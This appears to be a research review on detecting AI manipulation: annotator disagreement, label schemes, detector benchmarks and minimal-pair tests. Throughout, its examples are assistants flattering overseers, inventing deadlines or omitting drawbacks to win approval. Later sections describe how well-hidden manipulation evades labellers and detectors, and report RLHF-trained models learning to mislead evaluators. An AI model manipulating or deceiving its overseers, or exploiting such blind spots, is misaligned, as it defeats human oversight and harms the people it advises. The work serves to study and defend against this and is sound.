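Three annotators split 2-1 on about 27% of the MentalManip dialogues, but that rate doesn't reveal why they disagreed. Random mistakes would produce it if every dialogue had a clear right answer and each annotator mislabelled one dialogue in ten at random. The same rate would appear without any mistakes if people were evenly divided on 36% of the dialogues and agreed on the rest, because three annotators would split on three quarters of the divided ones. The majority label would be right about 97% of the time in the first case, but it would be decided by chance on the divided dialogues in the second.

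*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement in safety labels: annotators who misunderstand the task or do it badly, instructions that leave room for interpretation, and differences in values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams, identifies five: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. For manipulation, it is useful to distinguish disagreement caused by carelessness, missing context, different concepts of manipulation, and vagueness in the concept itself.

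**Carelessness** includes lapses of attention, fatigue and misread instructions. Oesterling and colleagues found a clear case of misreading in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the question was about the chatbot's reply. An annotator of ChatbotManip could similarly react to the user's manipulation rather than the chatbot's.

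To detect random slips, researchers can show annotators some of the same dialogues again a few weeks later. People seldom make the same slip twice, so a careless annotator's answers will change. But an annotator who has misread the question will make the same mistake both times, and researchers can discover this only by talking to the annotator or looking for a pattern in the answers. Fatigue should appear as a drift over a long session, for instance towards more yeses.

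Careful people can disagree because they have to guess at missing context. One of the dialogues that *SELF-PERCEPT*'s annotators found hardest comes from the reality show *Survivor*. Three contestants are bickering, and one answers a question with "Do you want to ask me that question again?" This could be a threat or only exasperation, depending on the tone of voice. Annotators might have agreed at once if they had heard the recording. Some annotators may also have more context than others. In one MentalManip dialogue labelled manipulative, a speaker tells someone called Logan, or Wolverine, that "we are the future... not them". An annotator who has seen the X-Men films knows who is talking and what he wants, while another has only the speech.

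To test whether annotators disagree because they are missing information, researchers could randomly give half of them the recording, the preceding scene, or the fact that a claimed deadline doesn't exist, and see whether the split disappears. A simpler test with MentalManip would be to ask annotators which films they recognised and compare their answers with those of people who didn't recognise them. Training more annotators or rewriting the definition wouldn't help with disagreement caused by missing information.

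**Different concepts of manipulation** lead even careful people who know all the facts to disagree. Klenk discusses an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, when the buyers know exactly why the agent did it. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden will say that this isn't manipulation. Klenk thinks it is, and he proposes that a person manipulates by choosing a means of influence because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. An annotator who agrees with him will want to know why the speaker chose these words, which a short transcript rarely shows, so annotators with different concepts can also need different amounts of context.

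Such differences should be stable. An annotator who requires manipulation to be hidden will say no to the cookies both today and next month, and will also say no to an openly announced guilt trip. Researchers can also check whether two annotators differ only in strictness. If they do, nearly everything that the one who uses the label less often calls manipulation will also be called manipulation by the other. If they have different concepts, each will say yes to some examples that the other rejects. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their annotators set a higher threshold than others, but they did not report whether the answers fitted the pattern expected from a difference in strictness alone.

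Confidence ratings for the ReaMent dialogues suggest that annotators who disagreed with the majority were not usually hesitating. For each dialogue, Gao and colleagues calculated what share of the annotators' total confidence belonged to those who voted with the majority. They took the median of 1.00 and mean of 0.87 as a sign of confident agreement, but the share is 1 whenever the annotators are unanimous, even if all of them were unsure. In a 2-1 split, equal confidence would give a share of 0.67, yet a quarter of the dialogues scored about 0.64 or less. Since only a third of the dialogues were disputed, the outvoted annotator must have been more confident than the average of the other two in roughly three quarters of the disputes.

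The hint is weak, because people use confidence scales differently. Some of MentalManip's annotators rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for nearly everything, and across its 17 annotators, confidence had no clear relation to agreement with others (a correlation of −0.21, which could easily be chance).

**Vagueness** remains even when annotators are careful, know the facts and mean the same thing by the word. The assistant in the running example can pay the overseer one compliment or six before asking for approval, and the meaning of "manipulation" doesn't settle how many compliments turn politeness into manipulation. Researchers could show people versions with one to six compliments, in random order and more than once, and ask whether each is manipulative. If each person consistently switches from no to yes at the same number, but that number differs between people, they differ in strictness.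 If the same person's answer about three compliments changes from one showing to the next, while their answers about one and six stay the same, the concept is probably vague around three.

MentalManip couldn't record this kind of doubt directly. Annotators could answer "cannot decide" about the technique and the victim's vulnerability, but they had to answer yes or no on the main question of whether the dialogue was manipulative. Someone who thought a dialogue was borderline still had to choose, and the result looks like a disagreement between two firm opinions.

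The causes also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous instruction often means choosing between values. If researchers settle the question of the compliments by writing "more than three counts" into the guide, annotators will agree more, but on a boundary that wasn't part of anyone's concept before. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity, since annotators can share a misreading or a flawed assumption. Students who had all learned that any appeal to emotion is manipulative would have a very high kappa but would mislabel sincere apologies. Annotators who had all fallen for a manipulative message could agree just as closely that it wasn't manipulative.

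### Four ways to handle a disputed label

In one disputed example, the assistant writes that the overseer is one of the few managers who would grasp the plan so quickly, and then asks for approval. Two of the three annotators, Ines and Tom, call the message manipulative, while Ruth calls it ordinary politeness.

Under majority vote the label is 1, the same as for the invented deadline, and Ruth's vote is not recorded. A classifier that gives the message a probability of 0.67, which matches the share of annotators who said yes, has a cross-entropy loss of 0.41, and training pushes the probability up towards 1. Dropping Ruth's vote is sensible if she made a mistake because she was tired, since independent mistakes mostly cancel out. If she has a different concept of manipulation, the detector learns the concept that two of these three annotators happened to share, and another three might have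 reversed the label. In MentalManip's majority version, 802 yes labels and 283 no labels went against an annotator's vote.

The second option is to keep only unanimous cases, which drops the message from the training data. Gao and colleagues do this for both MentalManip and their own dataset, ReaMent, to get reliable labels. It removes 27% of MentalManip and 33% of ReaMent. In MentalManip, the loss is easy to miss because the share of manipulative dialogues only falls from 70% to 69%.

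These dialogues are generally the ones nearest the boundary, where close to half of people would say yes. Three votes are a crude way to find them. A dialogue that divides people evenly will still get three identical votes a quarter of the time and be kept, while one on which 95% of people agree will get a split vote about one time in seven and be removed. But most of what the filter removes is probably borderline or hard to judge. A detector trained on the rest learns mostly from compliments that nobody minds and compliments that everybody minds, so it has to extrapolate to score the ones in between, including the assistant's message. Testing it only on unanimous dialogues won't reveal the problem, because the test leaves out the same cases.

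Soft labels keep the division of opinion. The target is the share of annotators who said yes, here 0.67, and the loss becomes

*L* = −[0.67 ln *p* + 0.33 ln(1 − *p*)].

The loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when *p* is 0.67. Raising *p* to 0.90 increases the loss to about 0.84, whereas under majority vote it would have reduced the loss. The output now estimates the share of people who would call a message manipulative, so a developer should not read it as the probability that the message is manipulative.

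The choice of label affects what an AI system learns. Suppose the system's reward is the chance of approval minus 0.3 times the detector's score, and the detector has learned its labels exactly. The flattering message has a 0.90 chance of approval, so its reward is 0.60 under the majority label and 0.70 under the soft one. A plain argument with a 0.70 chance of approval and a detector score of 0.05 gets 0.685, so training favours it over flattery only under the majority label. If Tom had voted with Ruth, the penalty for the flattering message would have fallen from 0.30 to zero under the majority label, but only from 0.20 to 0.10 under the soft one. Soft labels avoid such jumps, but developers may need a larger penalty to discourage behaviour that only some people object to.

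With three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one annotator's mistake moves it by a third. The 123 judgments per conversation in DICES give a far more precise share, but few projects could afford that many for thousands of dialogues. A soft label also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A share of 0.67 may mean that Ruth, the one dissenter, wasn't paying attention, or that a third of the population would side with her.

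Modelling each annotator separately keeps the most information. Oesterling and colleagues first use language models to mark which of several hundred concepts, such as a mention of a weapon, are present in each text. They then fit a simple model to each person's labels, which treats a text as safe unless some concept or combination of concepts counts against it. To check the method, they had GPT-4o judge texts under two sets of instructions, one treating weapons as acceptable and the other drugs, and the fitted models recovered the difference. Applied to the human judgments in DICES, the method showed that some annotators objected whenever the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions hadn't made clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

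For the assistant's message, the three models might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and they might also help to explain the split. If Ruth's model shows that she never objects to compliments, she probably has a different concept of manipulation. If she has objected to similar compliments before, a slip or some detail of this dialogue is a more likely explanation. Researchers have enough labels to try this, since MentalManip has on average about 700 retained judgments per annotator and ReaMent has 1,250, compared with 350 in DICES. ReaMent is less suitable for comparing annotators, because each of its four groups of three labelled a different set of dialogues.

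Manipulation by omission is a serious obstacle for this approach. Oesterling and colleagues allow only concepts that are present in a text to count against it, which works for drugs and weapons. But if an assistant manipulates someone by failing to mention a weekend offline, a list of the concepts in its message won't capture the omission. Researchers would have to add the relevant facts to the example, so that "omits a drawback the speaker knows about" could itself be a concept on the list.

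Developers who have individual models must still decide whose predictions to use. They can average them, which for this message gives 0.63, or take the strictest. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something close to the second approach. They add the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group counts. This stops the majority from outvoting minorities, but it could also penalise a sincere compliment because one group dislikes compliments. Developers could instead use jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues in which the developer chooses what sorts of people sit on a panel and a model predicts how each would vote. A panel of overseers who approve such plans for a living might side with Ruth, while a panel of people who have been talked into bad contracts might side with Ines and Tom.

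## How closely do trained detectors follow human judgment?

The best detector in the 2024 MentalManip study matched the annotators' majority verdict on 74.8% of the test dialogues. A program that always answered "manipulative" would have matched it on 72.0%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of the simplest baseline, such as always giving the same answer, and of a single human annotator.

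### The first results, on film dialogue

Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of their dialogues to test several language models that were current at the time. The most accurate was Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning on MentalManip's training dialogues. On the version of the dataset that keeps only dialogues with unanimous verdicts, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 68.8% for always answering "manipulative". RoBERTa, a model about a hundredth of the size, came within half a percentage point of Llama-2-13B on both versions of the dataset.

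Despite these accuracies, the rate of false alarms was high. The study reports precision (the share of flagged dialogues that were labelled "manipulative") and recall (the share of manipulative dialogues that the model flagged). These figures imply that the fine-tuned Llama model wrongly flagged about 38% of the harmless dialogues in the unanimous version and about 52% in the majority version. Its accuracy stayed above 74% only because few of the test dialogues were harmless. A filter had selected nearly all of these harmless dialogues for suspicious content, which made them unusually hard to classify, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower in everyday conversation.

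Pairs of MentalManip annotators agree about 82% of the time. If the fine-tuned model was as accurate on disputed dialogues as on the rest, it agreed with any one annotator about 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a program that always answered "manipulative". By this measure, the model closed about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a human annotator. To qualify, each ReaMent annotator had to match at least 85% of a sample of the unanimous labels, while the best model matched 76.8%. This shows only that some people can do better than the model, because applicants who scored below 85% were not hired.

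GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, scored 65.7% and 63.2% on the two versions, below the trivial baseline on both. Three worked examples in the prompt raised its scores to 72.4% and 67.2%. When Wang and colleagues ran it on all 899 dialogues that the annotators had unanimously called harmless, it flagged 312 (35%) as manipulative. Two smaller Llama-2 models, without fine-tuning, flagged 895 and 879.

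Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to confusion between manipulation and general toxicity. They had noticed that GPT-4 tended to call a dialogue manipulative if it contained profanity or other abuse, even when nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. This is plausible but can't explain all the errors, because GPT-4 Turbo also missed about 32% of the manipulative dialogues. The test also included many harmless dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had already wrongly flagged as manipulative during the search for candidates.

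Researchers could easily test the toxicity explanation by running a detector on two wordings of the same scene. Wang and colleagues rewrote some profane passages in milder language to spare the annotators, while keeping the context, and the original film scripts still exist. If the detector flags the original but not the milder version, it is reacting to the swearing.

### Results since then

Newer studies mostly report improvements over other detectors, so it is unclear how closely their detectors match human judgment. Gao and colleagues report that their training method, which adds machine-written dialogues and explanations, improves accuracy by 14.0% over the strongest alternative they tried. It improves macro-F1, a score that gives the manipulative and harmless categories equal weight however common they are, by 27.3%. The larger gain in macro-F1 suggests that much of the improvement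 came on the rarer label, where a detector that mostly gives the common answer does badly. As a human benchmark, two annotators of their ReaMent dataset agree on about 78% of dialogues.

*SELF-PERCEPT* set models the harder task of naming the tactics. Its two-stage prompt asks the model to list what people in the conversation said and did, then infer their attitudes from that list. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 42% on MultiManip, the reality-show dataset, compared with 27% for a plain question. On MentalManip the figures were 45% and 11%. These figures can't be compared with yes-or-no accuracies. Half of the MultiManip dialogues are not manipulative, so if a correct answer means getting the whole set of labels right, answering "no manipulation" every time would score about 50%, which is better than GPT-4o.

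The improvements are also uncertain. The new prompt beats a prompt with a few worked examples by three points, or about seven of MultiManip's 220 dialogues. The published F1 of 0.37 is also odd, because F1 is an average of precision and recall, and 0.37 is higher than both the precision (0.31) and the recall (0.20).

For ChatbotManip, Contro and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned classifier did about as well as the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted without examples, but they considered such classifiers not yet reliable enough for real-world oversight. The warning interface that Smith and colleagues described in 2026 gets the chatbot's current tactic from the chatbot's own plan, which no outside observer would have. When they also tried to identify the tactics with an independent classifier, its kappa was below 0.11, barely better than chance.

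Some apparent detector errors are errors in the labels. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a script determined when a chatbot should use a dark pattern, meaning a design trick that steers people against their own interests. Human coders found the intended pattern in 88% of the scripted turns, and found some dark pattern in 2% of the turns that were supposed to be neutral. If scored against the script, a detector that agreed perfectly with the coders would seem to miss about one scripted manipulation in eight. Any dataset has this problem if its labels come from the instructions given to a model instead of from people's judgments of what the model did.

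### A detector trained on sales chats

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough results for recent models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a study of company chatbots with a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

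For 540 everyday decisions, the researchers recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommends on its own, then gave the model an operator instruction to promote the other. This produced 619,600 replies. Each customer message discloses one personal circumstance, which is distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask. A matched message says the opposite, for instance that money is not an issue. Two LLM judges labelled every reply for whether it pushed the operator's option and whether it used the disclosure to persuade the customer.

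In the central test, a detector must separate replies that exploit the disclosure from ordinary sales talk. All the replies push the option, and half are of each kind, so guessing scores 50%. A classifier that counts words and word pairs reaches about 64%. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the task, reaches 79.3% from the reply alone and 83.0% when it also reads the customer's message. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, prompted without training on the task, average at most 62%. Neither is its maker's strongest model, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

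Prompted judges do surprisingly badly here, given that prompted judges also supplied the labels. But the labelling judges knew the operator's goal and scored the reply sentence by sentence, whereas the judges under test saw only the conversation and gave one overall answer. On replies where two human annotators agreed, the labelling judges' consensus matched them 96% of the time. A language model may answer a narrow question about a known goal fairly accurately and still be poor at finding manipulation unaided.

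The fine-tuned detector matched its test labels about as closely as the two human annotators matched each other, but it had an easier test. Its 83% accuracy on a test divided evenly between two answers corresponds to a kappa of 0.66, while the annotators agreed on exploitation with a kappa of 0.69. The detector's test contained only replies on which both labelling judges agreed, whereas the annotators had to label the awkward cases too. Over the whole dataset, the judges agreed on exploitation only moderately (an alpha of 0.60).

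Jiang and colleagues also tested whether people and a detector could tell if a sales push came from a hidden instruction or from the model's own inclination. When the instruction was open about its aim, the two annotators were right on 64% and 80% of 50 replies, and a detector reading the reply did better, at 88%. When the instruction also told the model to hide its goal and sound neutral, the annotators fell to 56% and 66%, and the detector to 58%. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a concealed aim would have to make this judgment, and neither the annotators nor the detector could make it reliably from the text when the model was told to hide its goal.

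### How Google DeepMind checked its judge

Akbulut and colleagues needed a judge that could count eight manipulative cues in thousands of conversations. To check the judge, they collected 499 model turns from 271 conversations, some of them with simulated users. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and outside experts and the research team added more. If the crowd annotations were spread evenly, there would be about 1.35 for each cue in each turn, which is enough to check the judge's overall accuracy but too few to show how much people disagree about a particular turn.

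The judge's agreement with human labels depended heavily on which examples the researchers used. For each cue, they assembled clear positive and negative cases, labelled by two to five university professors who study manipulation and influence. On these, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. They then built a challenge set from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. The updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 against their labels.

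An accuracy of 0.573 may be worse than the trivial baseline of flagging every response. If the two figures are totals over all eight cues, they imply that this baseline would have matched the human labels more often than the judge did, provided the judge flagged more than about 37% of the challenge responses. The test was deliberately hard, and any judge will score poorly on a sample without easy negatives. Still, the challenge set covers the disputed part of the boundary, and the judge's verdicts there were only weakly related to those of the two people.

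In a third exercise, experts relabelled a small number of challenge responses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the LLM judge, and −0.046, no better than chance, between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, representation of the cues. That reading is generous, because an alpha of 0.15 is very low, the sample was small, and alpha tends to be low whenever nearly all the examples are of one kind.

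The more important result may be that experts and laypeople did not agree at all. The judge is closer to the experts than to laypeople, which is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants a detector for the experts' theory of manipulation but should worry anyone trying to detect manipulation in the ordinary sense, since laypeople's judgments define that concept.

The judge did detect the large difference between experimental conditions mentioned earlier, 30.3% of responses against 8.8%. But participants who interacted with the model instructed to manipulate did not consistently change their minds more often. On public policy, both versions of the model moved people more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between them. On finance, the instructed version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing beliefs or getting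 people to invest their bonus. On health, it reversed more beliefs.

Individual cues had mixed associations with influence too. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned some group or sowed doubt about their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Stubborn participants may provoke more appeals to guilt, which would produce a negative association even if such appeals worked.

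So a detector of manipulative cues doesn't measure how much a message will influence people. That isn't a defect if manipulation is wrong because of the process it uses, as under DeepMind's definition. But human labels are still needed, because a detector trained on whether people changed their minds would flag good arguments and miss clumsy guilt trips.

### From one setting to another

A detector that had learned the concept of manipulation should recognise it in places unlike its training data. In the MentalManip study, Wang and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test. They fine-tuned models on seven existing datasets about related subjects, such as hate speech and mental stress, and tested them on manipulation. Llama-2-13B still labelled almost every dialogue manipulative. Its best result, 72.7% on the unanimous dialogues, came after training on posts about stress. RoBERTa flagged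 no dialogues at all after training on hateful comments from the Fox News website. Training on hostile or distressed language did little to help these models recognise manipulation.

Moving a manipulation detector from films to courtrooms would be a fairer test, because the concept stays the same. Gao and colleagues mention a suitable dataset, LegalCon, with 1,038 courtroom exchanges. A barrister who presses a witness with leading questions uses many of the phrases a film character would use to intimidate someone, but everyone in the room knows the barrister's role and the judge can stop the questioning. A detector trained on films could easily flag the whole cross-examination. Researchers would have to run it on the courtroom dialogues without retraining, because training a separate detector for each dataset shows only that manipulation is learnable in both.

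Jiang and colleagues ran nine tests of this kind on their sales chats. The table gives some results as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen exploitative reply above a randomly chosen non-exploitative one, so 50% is chance. The starting figures differ because some detectors had far fewer training examples.

| What differed between training and test | AUROC without the difference | AUROC with it |
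|---|---|---|
| One of twelve topics, such as travel, absent from training | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| One family of models absent from training | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Replies paraphrased, with the most telling phrases banned | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Customers' disclosures worded in new ways | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| One of the four vulnerabilities absent from training | 84.0% | 73.0% |

New topics and new models made little difference. Banning phrases such as "given your" lowered the detector's score by only about three points, which suggests that it uses more than stock wording. It did worst on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from its training data. Models tend to exploit each vulnerability with a different tactic. They offer distressed customers emotional relief, present the cost as a saving or investment to those short of money, and offer lonely customers someone to rely on. Leaving out a vulnerability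 therefore removes most examples of one tactic. One hope for learned detectors is that they will recognise tactics nobody listed. This one did so to some extent, since 73% is well above chance, but it lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

The ease of moving between topics is only limited reassurance, because all twelve topics use the same format, in which a customer sends one message about two options and a chatbot answers. Moving from insurance to travel within that format is a much smaller change than moving from a film script to an office.

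DarkBench, a benchmark that Kran and colleagues published in 2025, measures how often chatbots show manipulative design patterns, including sneaking, sycophancy and tactics to keep users talking. The film characters in MentalManip intimidate, accuse and belittle each other, but they don't try to make customers spend more time in an app. DarkBench scores chatbots rather than detectors, but researchers could use its labelled responses to test whether a detector trained on films recognises these patterns.

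Models' tendency to manipulate also varies between tasks. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, including bargaining, debating and selling products with known defects. They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five environments. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. The rankings for debate and sales were negatively correlated, at −0.54.

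With only six models, each correlation is imprecise. The environments also measure different things. In the bargaining game, manipulation means overstating the value of a resource by more than 10%. In the debate, it means shifting the jurors' beliefs towards a false claim. In the village game, the score is how little a player contributes to a common pool, which most people would more readily call selfish than manipulative. Part of the low correlation may therefore come from the different scoring methods rather than the models. Zaman and colleagues scored behaviour with fixed rules and did not test a trained detector. But their results suggest that validating a detector on one task may not be enough, because the same model may manipulate differently, or not at all, on another task.

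Akbulut and colleagues had validated their judge on public policy conversations, so they did not use it to count cues in the finance and health experiments. They also found that participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. This finding is about how people react to a model, not how they label its messages, but it gives a reason to doubt that labels from one country will work everywhere. A reader in one country may see an appeal to family duty as an ordinary reason, while a reader in another sees it as a guilt trip. Only annotators from both countries could show whether a detector matches only one of these readings.

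### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 95% of the messages in a test are clear and 5% are borderline. One detector gets 98% of the clear messages right and guesses on the borderline ones, so its overall accuracy is 95.6%. Another does equally well on the clear messages but gets 90% of the borderline ones right, which brings its accuracy to 97.6%. The scores differ by only two points, although the first detector does no better than chance on borderline messages. DeepMind's judge, which scored 0.948 on clear cases and 0.573 on challenging ones, may be close to the first detector.

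Something similar may have happened with MentalManip, where the detector may have had no skill on borderline dialogues, the ones annotators disagreed about. If the model trained on majority labels did as well on unanimous dialogues as the model trained only on those, it was right on about 69% of the disputed ones. Always answering "manipulative" would have been right on 74% of them. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two separately trained models.

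Average accuracy is even less informative when the category is rare. Jiang and colleagues also tested detectors on a more natural mixture of replies, in which only 9.1% were exploitative pushes. About a third of the best detector's flags were false alarms, and it missed about a third of the real cases. Its accuracy was still about 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 91%.

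Detectors may also miss more manipulation of the people who most need protection. DeBERTa missed 28.6% of the exploitative pushes from open-source models when customers had said that money was tight, compared with 10.4% when they had said that money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a sympathetic reply to someone in difficulty and an exploitative one share most of their words. Both mention the customer's situation but use it for different purposes, which a manipulation detector has to tell apart.

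A classifier can even reach high accuracy by picking up something unrelated to the intended concept. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studies language models playing Werewolf, a game in which a few secret "wolves" must deceive the other players. Classifiers trained on the players' words identified the wolves very accurately. But they also separated two groups of honest players, those with special roles and ordinary villagers. The classifiers could evidently pick up a player's role from how the player talked, so their success with the wolves didn't prove that they had learned to detect deception. The paper therefore treats high accuracy as a sign that a classifier is relying on something other than deception. Researchers could run the same check on a manipulation detector by training it to separate two sets of harmless conversations, such as dialogue from two kinds of film. If it separates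 these as easily as it separates manipulative conversations from harmless ones, its original score is suspect.

### Testing the boundary itself

To test whether a detector distinguishes manipulative messages from acceptable ones as people do, researchers need minimal pairs, which are examples that people judge differently but that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, an assistant might tell its overseer that a supplier's offer expires tonight. The wording is identical in both versions, but the deadline is real in only one. A detector whose only input is the message must give both versions the same score, so it can classify at most one correctly.

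Jiang and colleagues built pairs from their sales chats by keeping the chatbot's reply and replacing the customer's disclosure with its opposite. For example, a reply that had exploited a customer's lack of money now answered a customer who had plenty. The two LLM judges then labelled the new combinations. On 4,226 combinations from replies whose label flipped, a detector given only the reply scored 50.0%, because each reply appeared equally often with each label. A detector given only the customer's message scored 59.1%, and DeBERTa, given both, scored 96.1%. In the ordinary test, adding the customer's message had raised DeBERTa's accuracy by only 3.7 points, which on its own would have suggested that context hardly mattered.

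The detector scored 96.1% after training on pairs of the same type, so the result shows that a model can learn the distinction from suitable examples, not that a detector trained in the usual way already makes it. Many of the altered conversations were also unnatural. For example, a chatbot might sympathise about money with a customer who has just said that money is no issue. The judges considered only 14.3% of the altered combinations natural, against 40.0% of the originals. A detector might do well by noticing the mismatch, but this one still scored 93.7% on the natural combinations. A more serious limit is that language models supplied the labels, so people would have to judge the pairs before anyone could say that the detector follows human judgment.

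Some pairs should differ in a way that doesn't change people's verdict. For example, researchers could remove the swearing, rename the speakers or replace the supplier with a caterer. A detector whose output changes on these pairs relies on a cue that people ignore. The test also needs pairs on which people's verdict does change, because a detector whose output never changes within a pair would pass this part.

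Adding context tests whether a detector's score changes for the same reasons as people's judgments. When people judge the message that leaves out the weekend offline, the share who call it manipulative might rise from 10% to 40% once they learn that the overseer's team works weekends, and to 85% once they learn that the assistant knew. The detector's score should rise at the same steps. If it jumps as soon as the word "weekend" appears, the detector is relying on a shortcut. Adding context also shows whether a detector lacks information or has it and can't use it, which a test on bare transcripts can't show.

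Researchers still need a supply of cases that people dispute. DeepMind's challenge set partly meets this need, but DeepMind used an earlier version of the judge to choose the examples, so the set can't contain manipulation that the earlier version missed. Researchers could instead choose messages on which annotators disagree, or on which two detectors built in different ways give different results. MentalManip already has 1,085 disputed dialogues, and researchers could easily report a detector's accuracy on these separately.

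On disputed cases, the detector's score should match the share of people who call the message manipulative, as with soft labels. Three annotators are too few to measure that share. With 30, the typical sampling error is about nine percentage points, and with 100 about five. A test of 200 messages with 30 judgments each would need 6,000 judgments, only slightly more than Akbulut and colleagues collected from crowd workers. Using them on a few hundred carefully built pairs would reveal more about the boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative messages than spreading them over thousands of easy messages.

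## What if the manipulation works on the people who supply the labels?

Accuracy, kappa and minimal pairs all rely on people's verdicts as the standard that a detector should meet. But some manipulation works only because nobody notices it. People who don't notice it will label it harmless, and a detector that matched their labels perfectly would miss it too. Here, a label counts as wrong if the person who gave it would withdraw it after learning what the AI system knew and did. Unlike ordinary disagreement between annotators, these errors may not be visible in the data, because everyone can agree on the wrong label.

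### How successful manipulation gets labelled harmless

The assistant's message that leaves out the weekend offline works only as long as the overseer doesn't notice that something is missing. An overseer who notices will ask about it, probably refuse the plan, and call the message manipulative. Otherwise, the overseer will approve the plan and have no reason to report the message. The label therefore depends on whether the tactic worked, and the most effective messages are the most likely to be mislabelled. This is a problem especially with covert manipulation, because someone who gives in to a more obvious tactic, such as a friend's sulking, usually knows what happened and can say so.

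The invented counts below show the effect on a dataset of 10,000 messages, each labelled by the overseer who received it.

| Type of message | Number | Overseer approves | Labelled manipulative | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,000 | 60% | 90 | 8,910 |
| Crude manipulation | 600 | 15% | 540 | 60 |
| Partly hidden manipulation | 300 | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| Well-hidden manipulation | 100 | 90% | 5 | 95 |

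The overseers got 9,605 labels right, or 96%, which would look excellent in a quality check. But they mislabelled 95 of the 100 well-hidden manipulations. A reviewer who checked 200 random messages would see only about two of these on average, and both might fool the reviewer too.

Even a detector that learned these labels exactly would give a well-hidden manipulation only a 0.05 probability of being manipulative, and an honest message 0.01. If the assistant's reward is the chance of approval minus 0.5 times that probability, an honest message earns 0.595 and a well-hidden manipulation earns 0.875, so training would favour the manipulation.

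More data of the same kind doesn't help. With ten times as many messages, annotators would mislabel 950 of the 1,000 well-hidden manipulations, which is still 95%. Adding annotators can make the labels worse. If three annotators each independently miss a case 30% of the time, their majority misses it 22% of the time. If each misses it 95% of the time, the majority misses it 99% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer each annotator is more likely to give.

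A detector can sometimes be more accurate than its labels. Well-hidden manipulation makes up only 1% of this dataset, so a small classifier may not learn the labels that wrongly mark it as harmless, and may instead score those messages by their resemblance to cruder manipulation. This works only if the two kinds are similar enough, and a larger dataset with the same errors would make the classifier more likely to learn the wrong labels.

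### Who is in a position to notice

People in a conversation know things that aren't in the transcript. The overseer knows whether the message felt rushed, what they had already heard about the supplier, and whether the compliment made them stop reading. Targets can therefore report open pressure well, but they can't report a hidden influence while it is still affecting them.

A month later, the same overseer has learned that the weekend staff couldn't open the records and that the offer due to expire "tonight" is still on the supplier's website. Labels collected then can catch omissions and lies that were invisible before, provided that the facts have come out. They also introduce a new error, because people may blame the adviser when honest advice turns out badly. And by then, some targets will hold the false belief too firmly to reconsider it.

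Outside observers aren't being flattered and have no stake in the decision. They can also compare conversations. If the assistant told forty managers on different evenings that the offer expired that night, each manager would see one plausible deadline, but anyone who read all forty messages would see the pattern. However, observers usually have only the transcript. The annotators in the study by Jiang and colleagues, for example, could not reliably spot a sales instruction that the chatbot had been told to conceal. Observers who could check the assistant's logs and the supplier's contract would do much better, but each label would cost much more.

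### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy using scores from a reward model trained on human judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this training makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the story, but they had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 to read it all. They earned more for correct verdicts.

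Training made evaluators approve the models' output more often, but hardly made it more correct. With a reward model specific to this task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. These rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increases.

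The untrained models often argued for wrong answers with irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended the same option throughout. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

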